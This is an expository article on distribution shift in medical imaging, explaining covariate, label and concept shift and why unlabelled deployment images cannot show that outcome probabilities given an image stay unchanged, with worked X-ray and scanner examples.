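# Testing whether P(Y|X) is unchanged in deployment when only images are observed

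## Images, outcomes and the three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data it is later used on. In medical imaging, the source is the population that supplied images with known outcomes, and deployment is the population on which the model now runs. A model fitted to the source estimates the probability of each outcome given an image. Its users usually assume that the same probabilities hold in deployment, so that two patients with identical images have the same risk of disease whichever hospital or year they come from. We call this assumption invariance. It is difficult to check because the obvious check needs outcomes, which are mostly unavailable in deployment.

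Suppose a hospital installs a classifier for chest X-rays. The software receives every image the hospital takes, but only a few patients go on to a CT scan or laboratory culture that can confirm the diagnosis. Those results arrive weeks later, and for most of the other patients nobody ever establishes whether the classifier was right. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that images in deployment come without ground-truth annotations, which makes performance difficult or impossible to assess. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run such systems, describes a further problem specific to clinics, where the system's recommendation may change the outcome needed to check it.

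Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a hypothetical clinic. In August the clinic trains a pneumonia predictor on the previous year's X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. For several months the predictor flags about 0.1% of patients, but one week in January it flags 5%. Because the predictor is the same, the images must have changed. Whether the predictor is still accurate, and how many patients really have pneumonia, depends on what else changed. Lipton and colleagues say it is impossible to work this out without assumptions about how images and outcomes vary together.

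### Notation and a worked example

Let X be the image and Y the outcome the model should predict. For a photograph of a skin lesion, Y might be a pathologist's biopsy finding, or it might be the word "suspicious" that a dermatologist wrote after looking at the photograph. Editing the photograph could change the dermatologist's word but not the biopsy finding. Puche-Sarmiento, D'Souza and Osorio-Valencia (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, compared chest X-ray labels taken from radiology reports with experts' readings of the images. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the report labels picked up only 1% of the cases the experts confirmed, mostly because the reports never mentioned the heart's size. Anyone who claims that P(Y|X) is unchanged therefore has to specify Y, because evidence that the claim holds for report labels may be very weak evidence that it holds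 for expert readings of the same images.

Four distributions describe how X and Y behave:

- P(X) is how often each kind of image turns up.
- P(Y) is how common each outcome is, which in medicine is the prevalence.
- P(Y|X), the conditional, is the probability of each outcome given the image.
- P(X|Y) is what the images of ill patients, or of healthy ones, tend to look like.

The joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each pairing of image and outcome, splits into these pieces in two ways:

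P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Both factorisations follow from the rules of probability, so they hold for any data. Where the distinction between the two populations matters, P stands for the source and Q for deployment, so invariance means Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X).

Real images have a great many pixels, but two kinds of image are enough to follow most of the arguments. Suppose every X-ray is either "opaque" or "clear", and Y is a diagnosis that a reliable laboratory test confirms. In the source 10% of patients are ill. Of the ill patients 80% have opaque images, and of the healthy ones 10% do. Per 1,000 patients that gives:

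| Source patients | Opaque | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

So 17% of source images are opaque. Among patients with opaque images 80 in 170 are ill, which makes P(ill|opaque) 0.47, and P(ill|clear) is 20/830, or 0.024. The classifier calls opaque images ill and clear images healthy. It errs on the 90 healthy patients with opaque images and on the 20 ill patients with clear ones, 11% of the total. (A rule that called everybody healthy would err on only 10%, but it would miss every ill patient, and no clinic wants that.)

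### What stays fixed and what changes

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) unchanged. A covariate is an input variable, here the image. In the example, the share of opaque images at the hospital might double from 17% to 34%, while 47% of patients with opaque images are still ill.

**Label shift**, called prevalence shift in medicine, is a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) unchanged. If a winter outbreak doubles the share of ill patients to 20%, but 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients still have opaque images, then 160 ill and 80 healthy people per 1,000 patients have opaque images. P(ill|opaque) therefore rises from 0.47 to 160/240, or 0.67, and P(ill|clear) rises from 0.024 to 0.053. P(Y|X) changes even though the disease and the scanner have not, because an opaque image is stronger evidence of illness when illness is more common.

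**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X) for any reason other than pure label shift, whether or not P(X) also changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) gives the example of patchy ground-glass opacity, a hazy appearance of the lung that a reader might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. A change in the rules or people that turn an image into a label is called an annotation shift, and it can leave the images unchanged. In an example from *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023), raising the threshold above which a measurement counts as positive changes P(Y|X), P(X|Y) and P(Y), but not P(X).

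| | P(X) | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | may change | usually changes | fixed |
| Label shift | changes | changes | fixed | usually changes |
| Concept shift | may change | may change | changes | changes |

The table includes the word "usually" because covariate shift and label shift can coincide. If the image determined the outcome, so that every ill patient had an opaque image and no healthy one did, a rise in illness would change P(X) and P(Y) but leave P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) unchanged, making it both kinds of shift. González and colleagues construct such a case from two classes whose measurements never overlap, then rule it out by requiring P(X|Y) to change in covariate shift. Diagnostic images are seldom that clear-cut, and the two shifts do not coincide in the opaque/clear example.

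Acquisition shift is a change in how images are taken, such as a new scanner or protocol. It is harder to classify. Dombrowski and colleagues treat it as a subcategory of covariate shift, which is correct only if the change leaves P(Y|X) the same, and that needs a separate argument.

### Where the names come from

The term "covariate shift" goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). The paper deals with sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from those in the population. Shimodaira proposed weighting each observation by the ratio of the two input densities. He showed that in large samples this weighting is best when the model has the wrong form, but ordinary unweighted fitting is best when the form is right.

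The umbrella term "dataset shift", for any difference between the joint distributions, comes from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 book edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. By then, researchers were using the vocabulary inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected the definitions in use and found one, by Cieslak and Chawla, under which covariate shift occurs when P(Y|X) changes, the reverse of the usual meaning. They proposed the definitions that most later work cites. These define covariate shift and label shift, which they called "prior probability shift", much as above, but tie each to a particular causal direction between image and outcome.

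Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to end the confusion, but their own concluding list describes prior probability shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed, which contradicts their formal definition a few pages earlier. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, define prevalence shift in the same way. That cannot be right in general, since P(ill|opaque) rose from 0.47 to 0.67 in the outbreak example. The error has little effect on the method of Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, which resamples source images to match an estimated prevalence and so in effect holds P(X|Y) fixed, as label shift requires. But a reader who took the definition at face value would conclude that a change in prevalence leaves a model's probabilities correct.

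Definitions also differ in scope. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, defines covariate shift as a change in P(X), with no condition on P(Y|X), so a paper that follows it can report "covariate shift" without assuming that P(Y|X) is unchanged. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses "concept shift" only for cases where P(X) stays the same. González and colleagues count at least seven other names for label shift, including "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift".

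That narrower usage has a practical motive. If P(X) and P(Y|X) may both change, there is very little left to reason from, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside as rare and, for now, impossible to solve. Hospitals can't ignore these cases as easily, because a new scanner and a new reporting guideline can arrive in the same month.

### Tests, weights and what depends on the assumption

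A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data, such as last year's images and this week's, come from the same distribution. Its false alarm rate is how often it rejects when nothing has changed, and users commonly set this at 5%. Its power is how often it rejects when something has changed, which depends on the size of the change and the amount of data. Suppose the share of opaque images rises from 17% to 25%, and the source archive is so large that its 17% is practically exact. With 100 deployment images, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the rise about half the time. With 1,000, it detects the rise almost every time. A failure to reject may therefore only mean that there were too few images.

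An importance weight is the ratio of deployment to source density, and it lets source cases stand in for deployment cases. To estimate the deployment error rate from source patients, each patient needs the weight Q(X,Y)/P(X,Y), which splits into two ratios:

Q(X,Y)/P(X,Y) = [Q(X)/P(X)] · [Q(Y|X)/P(Y|X)]

The hospital has plenty of images from which to estimate Q(X)/P(X), but it lacks the deployment outcomes needed to estimate Q(Y|X)/P(Y|X). If P(Y|X) is unchanged, the second ratio equals 1 and the hospital can estimate the weights from images alone. Lipton and colleagues suspect that this advantage is part of why researchers have studied covariate shift so much more than label shift, where the weight is Q(Y)/P(Y) and Q(Y) is not directly observed. The weights also require support overlap, meaning that the images seen in deployment could have occurred in the source, because where P(X) is zero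 there are no source patients to weight.

If the share of opaque images in the example doubles to 34%, opaque images get a weight of 2 and clear ones a weight of 0.66/0.83, or about 0.80. The 90 errors on healthy patients with opaque images then count as 180 and the 20 errors on ill patients with clear images as 16, so the estimated error rate rises from 11% to 19.6%. This estimate is correct under covariate shift. But if the extra opacity comes from a faulty detector, and only 20% of patients with opaque images are ill, the classifier is wrong about 80% of them. Its true error rate is then nearly 29%, assuming the illness rate among patients with clear images is unchanged. The estimate is still 19.6%, because the weights depend only on the images.

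The choice of remedy depends on the same assumption. A simple correction for label shift rescales the model's output probabilities to the new prevalence, and in the outbreak it would correctly change 0.47 to 0.67. Under covariate shift, 0.47 was still correct, so rescaling would make it wrong. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that this mistake can drastically degrade calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Conversely, harmonising images from a new scanner so that they resemble the old ones can restore a model's performance after an acquisition shift, but it will fail if the change was actually in prevalence.

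## What makes P(Y|X) stay the same or change

Whether P(Y|X) stays the same depends on how the images and labels were produced. In some datasets, a radiologist reads an X-ray and assigns the label from it. In others, a tumour affects how the image looks, and a biopsy supplies the label by confirming the tumour. New patients, equipment or guidelines affect these two processes differently.

### Would editing the image have changed the label?

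Castro and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by asking whether the label could have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image before it was labelled. If so, the image is a cause of the label. For example, an expert who outlines a prostate tumour on an MRI scan would draw a different outline on an edited scan. A biopsy result would stay the same, because it is a proxy for the disease, which is a cause of the scan's appearance.

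*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) calls predicting an effect from its cause **causal prediction** and predicting a cause from its effect **anticausal prediction**. In both cases, the model predicts the label from the image. Predicting a radiologist's reading is causal, and predicting a biopsy result is anticausal. Recognising handwritten digits, the paper's example, is also anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7.

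Some labels are harder to classify as causes or effects of the image. A radiology report looks like an effect of the image, but the radiologist may have relied more on blood tests than on the image. An annotator who knows a tumour's grade may draw its boundary differently. If an experienced reader's labels nearly always match the biopsy, one could argue that they stand in for the disease, which would make the task anticausal. Castro and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct answer and ask researchers to state which assumption they made.

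### Independent mechanisms

The direction matters because of a principle called the independence of cause and mechanism. The mechanism is the process that turns a cause into its effect, written P(effect|cause). According to the principle, the mechanism carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In an appendix to the preprint of their paper, Castro and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who refers patients for biopsy after seeing something suspicious on a scan. The radiologist follows referral guidelines that do not depend on how common suspicious scans are.

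In causal prediction the image is the cause, so P(X) and P(Y|X) are the two independent pieces. In anticausal prediction the independent pieces are P(Y) and P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) is a mixture of them that follows from Bayes' rule:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

Suppose the share of opaque X-rays rises from 17% to 24%, as it did in the winter outbreak. If Y is the laboratory diagnosis, and the disease looks the same as before, the prevalence must have doubled. P(ill|opaque) must then have gone up too, so the change in P(X) is informative about P(Y|X). If Y is instead a radiologist's reading of the X-ray, the extra opaque images are no reason to think the radiologist now reads opaque images differently.

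An unchanged P(Y|X) is only a default expectation, and real radiologists can violate it. A radiologist who has heard about an outbreak may be quicker to call a faint shadow pneumonia, and a hospital merger can bring in new patients and a new reporting guideline together. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that P(Y|X) has not changed because there is "no reason to assume" that it has. That inference is reasonable for a stable natural process, such as their example of the cell machinery that splices genetic transcripts, which probably works much the same way across species. It is weaker for a reading room, where the labels come from people working under a policy.

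Schölkopf and colleagues tested one consequence of the principle. If P(X) holds no information about P(Y|X), extra unlabelled inputs should not help a causal predictor, but they may help an anticausal one. They reanalysed published comparisons of semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together, with training on labelled data alone. In one set of 31 regression datasets, they judged seven to be anticausal and nine to be causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.016, the smallest value a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven datasets), but usually made little improvement on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65).

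The result fits the principle, but the datasets were few and the authors sorted them by their own judgement. It also concerns how informative P(X) is about P(Y|X) within one population, and does not show that P(Y|X) stays the same when the hospital changes. In 2020 Castro and colleagues knew of no systematic study that compared causal and anticausal tasks in medical imaging in this way.

### Five shifts in medical imaging

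Castro and colleagues add a third variable, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy. Nobody observes Z directly, and the image is an imperfect measurement of it. The joint distribution then splits differently for the two kinds of prediction:

- Causal: P(X,Y,Z) = P(Z) · P(X|Z) · P(Y|X)
- Anticausal: P(X,Y,Z) = P(Y) · P(Z|Y) · P(X|Z)

Each of their five shifts changes one factor while the others stay fixed. The last column of the table follows from the two factorisations.

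| Shift | Prediction | Factor that changes | Examples | P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | causal | P(Z) | age, sex, diet, genetics | fixed |
| Annotation | causal | P(Y\|X) | labelling policy, readers' experience | changes |
| Prevalence | anticausal | P(Y) | local disease rates, ratio of cases to controls | usually changes |
| Manifestation | anticausal | P(Z\|Y) | how the disease alters the anatomy | usually changes |
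| Acquisition | causal | P(X\|Z) | scanner, resolution, protocol | fixed |
| Acquisition | anticausal | P(X\|Z) | scanner, resolution, protocol | usually changes |

Population shift is the standard example of covariate shift. A radiologist who moves to a hospital with older patients sees different anatomy but, by assumption, would label any given image the same way. Castro and colleagues define this shift only for causal prediction. If Y is a biopsy result, older patients may have more disease, which is prevalence shift, or disease that looks different, which is manifestation shift. Having older patients is therefore an argument for covariate shift only when the label comes from the image.

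Annotation shift changes P(Y|X) directly. Two centres in an international project may use slightly different grading scales, or trainees may label the images at one centre and senior radiologists at the other. Castro and colleagues see no clear way to correct for this unless one can say how the labelling changed, and they expect that someone may have to relabel part of the data.

The winter outbreak is an example of prevalence shift. In manifestation shift, the disease is as common as before but looks different. Suppose a new strain makes 50% of ill patients' X-rays opaque instead of 80%. Of every 1,000 patients, 50 ill and 90 healthy ones now have opaque images, so P(ill|opaque) falls from 0.47 to 0.36. P(ill|clear) more than doubles, from 0.024 to 0.058, because half of the ill patients now have clear images.

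Several shifts often occur together. In an example from Castro and colleagues, a team trains a prostate cancer model on mostly younger patients, scanned for research on a high-resolution 3 T machine. The team then deploys the model in clinics with conventional 1.5 T machines, so both the anatomy and the image quality change. If anatomy and image quality are linked in the training data, the model may also learn that image quality predicts cancer.

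How a team selects its source patients can have similar effects. Dermatologists biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so suspicious lesions are overrepresented in a dataset with biopsy results. If the decision to biopsy depends on the photograph alone, P(Y|X) is the same among biopsied lesions as among all lesions, and only P(X) differs. But the dermatologist may also ask whether the lesion has been growing. If two lesions have identical photographs, the one with the worrying history is more likely to be biopsied and probably more likely to be malignant. P(Y|X) in the dataset then overstates the risk of malignancy for lesions that weren't biopsied. Selecting by outcome, for instance to get equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, produces a prevalence shift instead.

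### Is a new scanner a covariate shift?

Many authors treat acquisition shift, such as a change of scanner, as covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues class acquisition shifts this way "as they directly affect image appearance". Dombrowski and colleagues argue that a scanner alters the mapping from anatomy to image, and so alters X. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) names scanners as a common cause of covariate shift and, a few paragraphs later, as a cause of conditional shift, a change in P(X|Y). Castro and colleagues draw a more careful distinction, matching population shift to covariate shift and acquisition shift to a separate category, "domain shift".

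The argument from appearance shows only that P(X) changes. Whether P(Y|X) stays the same depends on how the label is produced. If a radiologist labels each image from the image alone, the scanner can influence the label only through the image, so P(Y|X) stays the same. If Y is a biopsy result, P(Y|X) may change. Dombrowski and colleagues restrict covariate shift to problems where the image causes the label, so by their definition a new scanner cannot cause covariate shift when the model predicts a biopsy result.

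A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose there are three kinds of tissue, and scanner B renders each of them one grey level brighter than scanner A:

| Tissue | P(ill\|tissue) | Grey level on A | Grey level on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 2 | 3 |
| Thin | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |

Grey level 3 means dense tissue on scanner A and medium tissue on scanner B. If a hospital trains its model on images from A and then switches to B, P(ill|level 3) drops from 0.60 to 0.20, even though its patients and their diseases are the same.

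Suppose the source contains equal numbers of images from both scanners, and that dense and medium tissue are equally common. A level-3 image is then equally likely to come from either machine, and its risk is the average, 0.40. If the hospital later takes 75% of its images on B, the risk for a level-3 image falls to 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.30. So including both scanners in the source is not enough to keep P(Y|X) fixed.

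Real images contain more than a grey level, however. A noise pattern or a text label in the corner may reveal which scanner produced the image. If so, "level 3 on A" and "level 3 on B" are different images, with risks of 0.60 and 0.20 regardless of the mix of scanners. Changing the mix then changes only P(X), which is covariate shift.

That conclusion also holds only if each scanner still serves comparable patients. If B served the intensive care unit in the source data and now serves outpatients, an image from B may carry a different risk even though the model can identify the scanner from the image.

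Roschewitz and colleagues tested scanner changes under favourable conditions, varying the proportions of scanners already in the data (two in a chest X-ray dataset and six in a mammography dataset). They drew from the same pool of patients for each scanner, so the relation between image and outcome within a scanner stayed the same by design. Overall, P(Y|X) then stays fixed if an image reveals its scanner, but may change otherwise. The results suggest that scanners do leave traces in images, since tests on image features from trained networks detected at least 80% of the changes in scanner mix with 250 mammography exams.

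A test that can tell two batches of 250 exams apart might still be unable to tell which batch a single image came from. It is fairly reasonable to call these experimental shifts covariate shifts, but the experiments offer little support for saying the same of the shift caused by a scanner the hospital bought last month, which contributed no images to the source data.

### Variables missing from the image

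The unrecognised scanner is one case of a more general problem. Let U be anything that affects the outcome but that the image does not fully show, such as a patient's medical history. The risk for a given image is an average over the possible values of U, weighted by how common each is among patients with that image:

P(y|x) = Σᵤ P(y|x,u) · P(u|x)

Even if the risk for each combination of image and U never changes, the average changes when the weights do.

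*A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (Vlontzos, Rueckert and Kainz, 2022) mentions lung nodules, which are more common in polluted cities than in the countryside. The image does not show the pollution, so a model treats both populations alike. In a similar case, suppose that Y is whether a biopsy finds a visible nodule to be cancerous, and that for identical images the risk is 0.7 for patients with long exposure to polluted air (U) and 0.3 for the rest. If 25% of patients have U, P(Y|X) is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. If the model moves to a city where 75% have U, P(Y|X) becomes 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60. If U leaves no trace in the images, P(X) can be exactly the same in both places.

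U often leaves a partial trace in the images. Suppose a certain texture appears in 80% of exposed patients' images and 20% of unexposed patients' images, and is related to risk only through exposure. When the exposed share rises from 25% to 75%, the share of images with the texture rises from 35% to 65%. The risk also rises, from 0.53 to 0.67 for images with the texture and from 0.33 to 0.47 for those without it. The hospital can see that the images have changed, but it would be wrong about both groups if it assumed a covariate shift.

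A shift in U is harmless in two situations. In the first, U makes no difference to the risk once the image is known. In the second, the image reveals U completely, as in the example of the recognisable scanner, so P(u|x) is always 0 or 1 and cannot change with the population.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) demonstrates the effect with tabular data on people. The researchers trained a model on data from West Virginia and evaluated it on data from Maryland, deliberately leaving educational attainment out of the inputs. Education is distributed differently in the two states, so omitting it changed P(Y|X) between them. Their method splits a loss of performance into parts due to changes in P(X) and in P(Y|X), and it attributed a substantial share to P(Y|X). An analyst who suspected education could then add it to the training data. This diagnosis relied on outcomes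 from Maryland, but a hospital usually has no outcomes from deployment.

If P(Y|X) changes because a variable is missing from the inputs, and that variable was recorded, adding it can restore invariance. Castro and colleagues recommend adding age when hospitals differ in the ages of their patients. The assumption is then that P(Y|X, age) is the same everywhere, which is often more plausible than assuming the same of P(Y|X).

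The problem is harder when U is unobserved. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) and *When Shift Happens* (2025) both consider a U that influences both images and outcomes. When the distribution of U changes, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once, so neither the covariate shift correction nor the label shift correction is valid. P(X,Y|U) stays fixed, but this is not visible in the data because U is unobserved.

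Some researchers try to get around this with proxies, recorded variables that carry indirect information about U, as a postcode does about air pollution. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) proves that with a proxy and a further kind of variable, called a concept, one can work out the expected outcome for each image in deployment under any change in the distribution of U. The proof assumes that the recorded variables are informative enough about U and that every value of U in deployment also occurred in the source, since the effect of a new value could not be learned from the source data.

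*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) handles weaker proxies, which look the same for several values of U, by using outcomes from several source populations. These methods still assume that everything observed relates to U in the same way in both populations. That assumption may be more believable than invariance given the image alone, but a hospital that has stored only images cannot use these methods.

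### Invariance for the image and invariance for its features

In practice, few people work with P(Y|X) for the full image. A neural network reduces the image to a feature vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and then to a single risk score. The probability of the outcome given the features can differ between source and deployment even when P(Y|X) is the same in both.

Suppose that the opaque X-rays in the running example are of two types, dense and faint. In both populations 80% of patients with dense opacities are ill, and a third of those with faint ones. Only the mix of the two types changes:

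| Per 1,000 patients | Dense | Faint | All opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, total | 50 | 120 | 170 |
| Source, ill | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Deployment, total | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| Deployment, ill | 88 | 20 | 108 |

For anyone who can distinguish dense from faint, this is a pure covariate shift. A feature that records only "opaque" or "clear" merges the two, and P(ill|opaque) rises from 0.47 to 0.64 (108/170). The lost distinction between dense and faint behaves like a hidden variable U.

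Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, make this point against a popular family of methods that look for features that predict well in the source and have the same distribution in source and deployment, in the hope that a model built on them will transfer. In the table above, the feature "opaque" meets the second requirement because its frequency is 17% in both populations, but its probabilities are still wrong in deployment. Johansson and colleagues note that the error is unobservable because detecting it would require deployment outcomes.

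They also stated that features inherit invariance in general only if the image can be reconstructed from them. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proved that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the features are *sufficient*. This means that P(Y|features) equals P(Y|X) in the source, so the full image adds nothing to the prediction. For example, merging dense and faint opacities would not break invariance if both carried the same risk.

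Tasche showed that sufficiency is also necessary for invariance to carry over to the features in every deployment population whose images could have occurred in the source. The idea of the proof is to take a deployment population of only the source patients with dense opacities, which is a covariate shift. If invariance carried over to the feature "opaque", P(ill|opaque) would have to equal P(ill|dense). The same argument applies to faint opacities, so P(ill|dense) and P(ill|faint) would have to be equal. In a single deployment population, invariance may still carry over to features that are not sufficient, for instance if the mix of dense and faint opacities stays the same.

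A single-number risk score is sufficient if it equals the true P(Y|X) in the source or is a one-to-one transformation of it, because it then keeps everything in the image that is relevant to the outcome. Real scores only approximate P(Y|X), so a test on model scores may find a change even when P(Y|X) has not changed. A yes-or-no prediction is worse because it is sufficient only if every image has one of just two risks, which is impossible when the risk varies continuously with what the image shows.

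Unlike covariate shift, label shift always carries over from images to features computed from them. If the images of ill patients have the same distribution as before, so does any feature computed from those images, and the same goes for healthy patients. Tasche calls covariate shift "fragile" by comparison.

Compression can break invariance in the scanner example, where invariance held because the image revealed which scanner had taken it. Developers often try to remove this information from the features to make a model robust to scanners. If they do so by converting grey levels back into tissue types, the features are sufficient in that example and invariance still holds. If they remove only the scanner's signature and keep the grey level, the risk at level 3 again depends on the mix of scanners.

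### Images that never occurred in the source

Invariance means that P(Y|X) equals Q(Y|X) for each image, so it can be checked only for images that occur in both the source and deployment populations. Where support overlap fails, some deployment images never occur in the source. In the scanner table, for example, grey level 4 never appears on scanner A, so a hospital that trained on A alone has no evidence about the risk at level 4. Tasche observes that two populations with no images in common can satisfy the formal definition of covariate shift, because a single function can describe the risk in both. But nobody could learn that function's values for the deployment images from source data.

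Johansson and colleagues construct a case in which this leads to complete failure. Two numbers between −1 and 1 describe each image, and the outcome is positive whenever the second number is above zero. The two numbers always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in deployment. The rule "positive if the first number is below zero" is therefore as accurate as the true rule on source images, but it is wrong for every deployment image. Each number on its own has the same distribution in both populations. Source outcomes and unlabelled deployment images give no grounds for preferring one rule over the other, even though P(Y|X) is the same in both populations.

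Even when the source and deployment images overlap, the source can contain too few images of some kind to estimate their risk well. Johansson and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition, that the source density be at least some positive number ε wherever deployment images occur. Suppose that one kind of image makes up 0.1% of a source archive of 10,000, or about ten patients, and becomes common in deployment. If four of the ten are ill, a 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from 0.12 to 0.74. The claim that the risk is unchanged then means very little, because the risk in the source is known so imprecisely.

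Overlap is hard to satisfy for whole images because it becomes less likely to hold as the inputs gain dimensions. No two X-rays are identical pixel for pixel, so any statement about P(Y|X) at one exact image requires assuming that similar images carry similar risks, and judging which images count as similar.

Compressing each X-ray to "opaque" or "clear" helps, because every deployment image then falls into a category that is common in the source. But the same compression broke invariance when dense and faint opacities changed places. Johansson and colleagues describe how discarding information brings the populations closer together but can introduce an error that nobody sees. Sufficient features would avoid this trade-off. A team can use source outcomes to check whether its features are sufficient, but only for the kinds of image that the source contains.

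## Why unlabelled images cannot confirm that P(Y|X) is unchanged

Suppose a hospital has a source archive so large that it knows P(X,Y) exactly, and so many deployment images that it knows Q(X) exactly, but no outcomes from deployment. It still can't work out Q(Y|X), because the rules of probability allow any Q(Y|X) to go with any Q(X). Statisticians say that Q(Y|X) is not **identified**, which means that more than one version of it fits the observable distributions and the stated assumptions, however much data there is.

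### When the images stay the same

The opaque and clear X-rays again serve as the example, with a laboratory diagnosis as the outcome. In deployment 17% of images are opaque, as in the source, but P(ill|opaque) has fallen from 0.47 to 0.20, perhaps because a harmless condition that looks the same on an X-ray has replaced much of the disease. Of the 170 patients per 1,000 with opaque images, 34 are now ill and 136 healthy. The classifier labels all 170 as ill, so it is wrong about the 136, and it still misses the 20 ill patients with clear images. Its error rate has therefore risen from 11% to 15.6%.

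A test that uses only images computes some statistic T from a batch of deployment images and rejects if T exceeds a threshold c. T might be the share of opaque images, the average of a feature, or the model's mean confidence. If the images are independent draws from Q(X), the probability of rejection is

Pr(T > c) = Σ Q(x₁) · Q(x₂) · … · Q(xₙ), summed over all batches for which T > c

Q(Y|X) does not appear in this formula, so T has the same distribution whether P(ill|opaque) is 0.47 or 0.20. If the hospital chooses c to give a 5% false alarm rate, the test's power against the fall to 0.20 is also 5%. Using a million images or a better statistic would not raise that power. The model's predictions and confidence scores don't help either, because the model computes them from the image.

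*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) makes the same point about performance estimates. If the inputs look identical in both populations, a sensible estimator will show no change in performance, yet the true change can be arbitrarily bad. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) altered only the outcomes in a set of loan records. The monitoring metrics did not change at all, and could not have, because they are computed without the outcomes.

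The argument also applies to monitors designed to ignore harmless shifts. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built one for pretrained models that predict from tabular data. It briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch, then checks how well the model still fits a set of cases with known outcomes. They prove that if the batch comes from the source input distribution, the monitor raises an alarm with probability at most α + 1/(K+1), where α is the chosen false alarm rate and K is the number of calibration runs. This bound on false alarms also caps the monitor's power to detect a change in P(Y|X) alone, because a batch with only that change still comes from the source input distribution. With α at 5% and K at 99, the cap is 6%.

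When images are not independent, an unchanged P(X) does not guarantee that a test on the images will do no better than chance. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) considers pooling uncertainty scores for individual stocks into an alarm for a whole trading strategy. Sanderink proves that no such alarm beats chance when the joint distribution of all the inputs in a batch is unchanged, and warns that an unchanged distribution for each input on its own is not sufficient. In a hospital, opaque images might still make up 17% of the total but arrive in clusters as an infection passes through a ward. A statistic that counts runs of opaque images could detect this change in the images, but somebody would still have to decide what the clusters imply about P(Y|X).

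### When the images change

Suppose the share of opaque images rises from 17% to 31%. A test with enough images will detect the rise, but we cannot tell from its size whether P(Y|X) has changed.

If the cause is an outbreak that leaves the disease looking the same, this is label shift. Let π be the new prevalence. Since 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have opaque images,

0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.31, so 0.70π = 0.21 and π = 0.30

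Of every 1,000 patients, 300 are ill, of whom 240 have opaque images and 60 have clear ones. Of the 700 healthy patients, 70 have opaque images. P(ill|opaque) is therefore 240/310, or 0.77. The classifier misclassifies the 70 healthy patients with opaque images and the 60 ill patients with clear ones, so its error rate is 13%.

If instead a neighbouring clinic with similar patients has started to refer people because their X-rays look opaque, the change is covariate shift. P(ill|opaque) stays at 80/170, so about 146 of the 310 patients with opaque images are ill and 164 are healthy. P(ill|clear) stays at 20/830, so about 17 of the other 690 are ill. Prevalence is (146 + 17)/1,000, or about 16%, and the error rate is (164 + 17)/1,000, or about 18%.

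A third possible explanation is a faulty detector that clouds the images of healthy patients. If it lowers P(ill|opaque) to 0.20 and leaves P(ill|clear) unchanged, 248 healthy patients have opaque images and the error rate is about 26%.

| | Outbreak (label shift) | Referrals (covariate shift) | Faulty detector (concept shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque images | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| P(ill\|opaque) | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
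| P(ill\|clear) | 0.087 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Prevalence | 30% | 16% | 8% |
| Error rate | 13% | 18% | 26% |

The hospital can see only the first row. Without any assumptions, the two conditional probabilities could each be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the error rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

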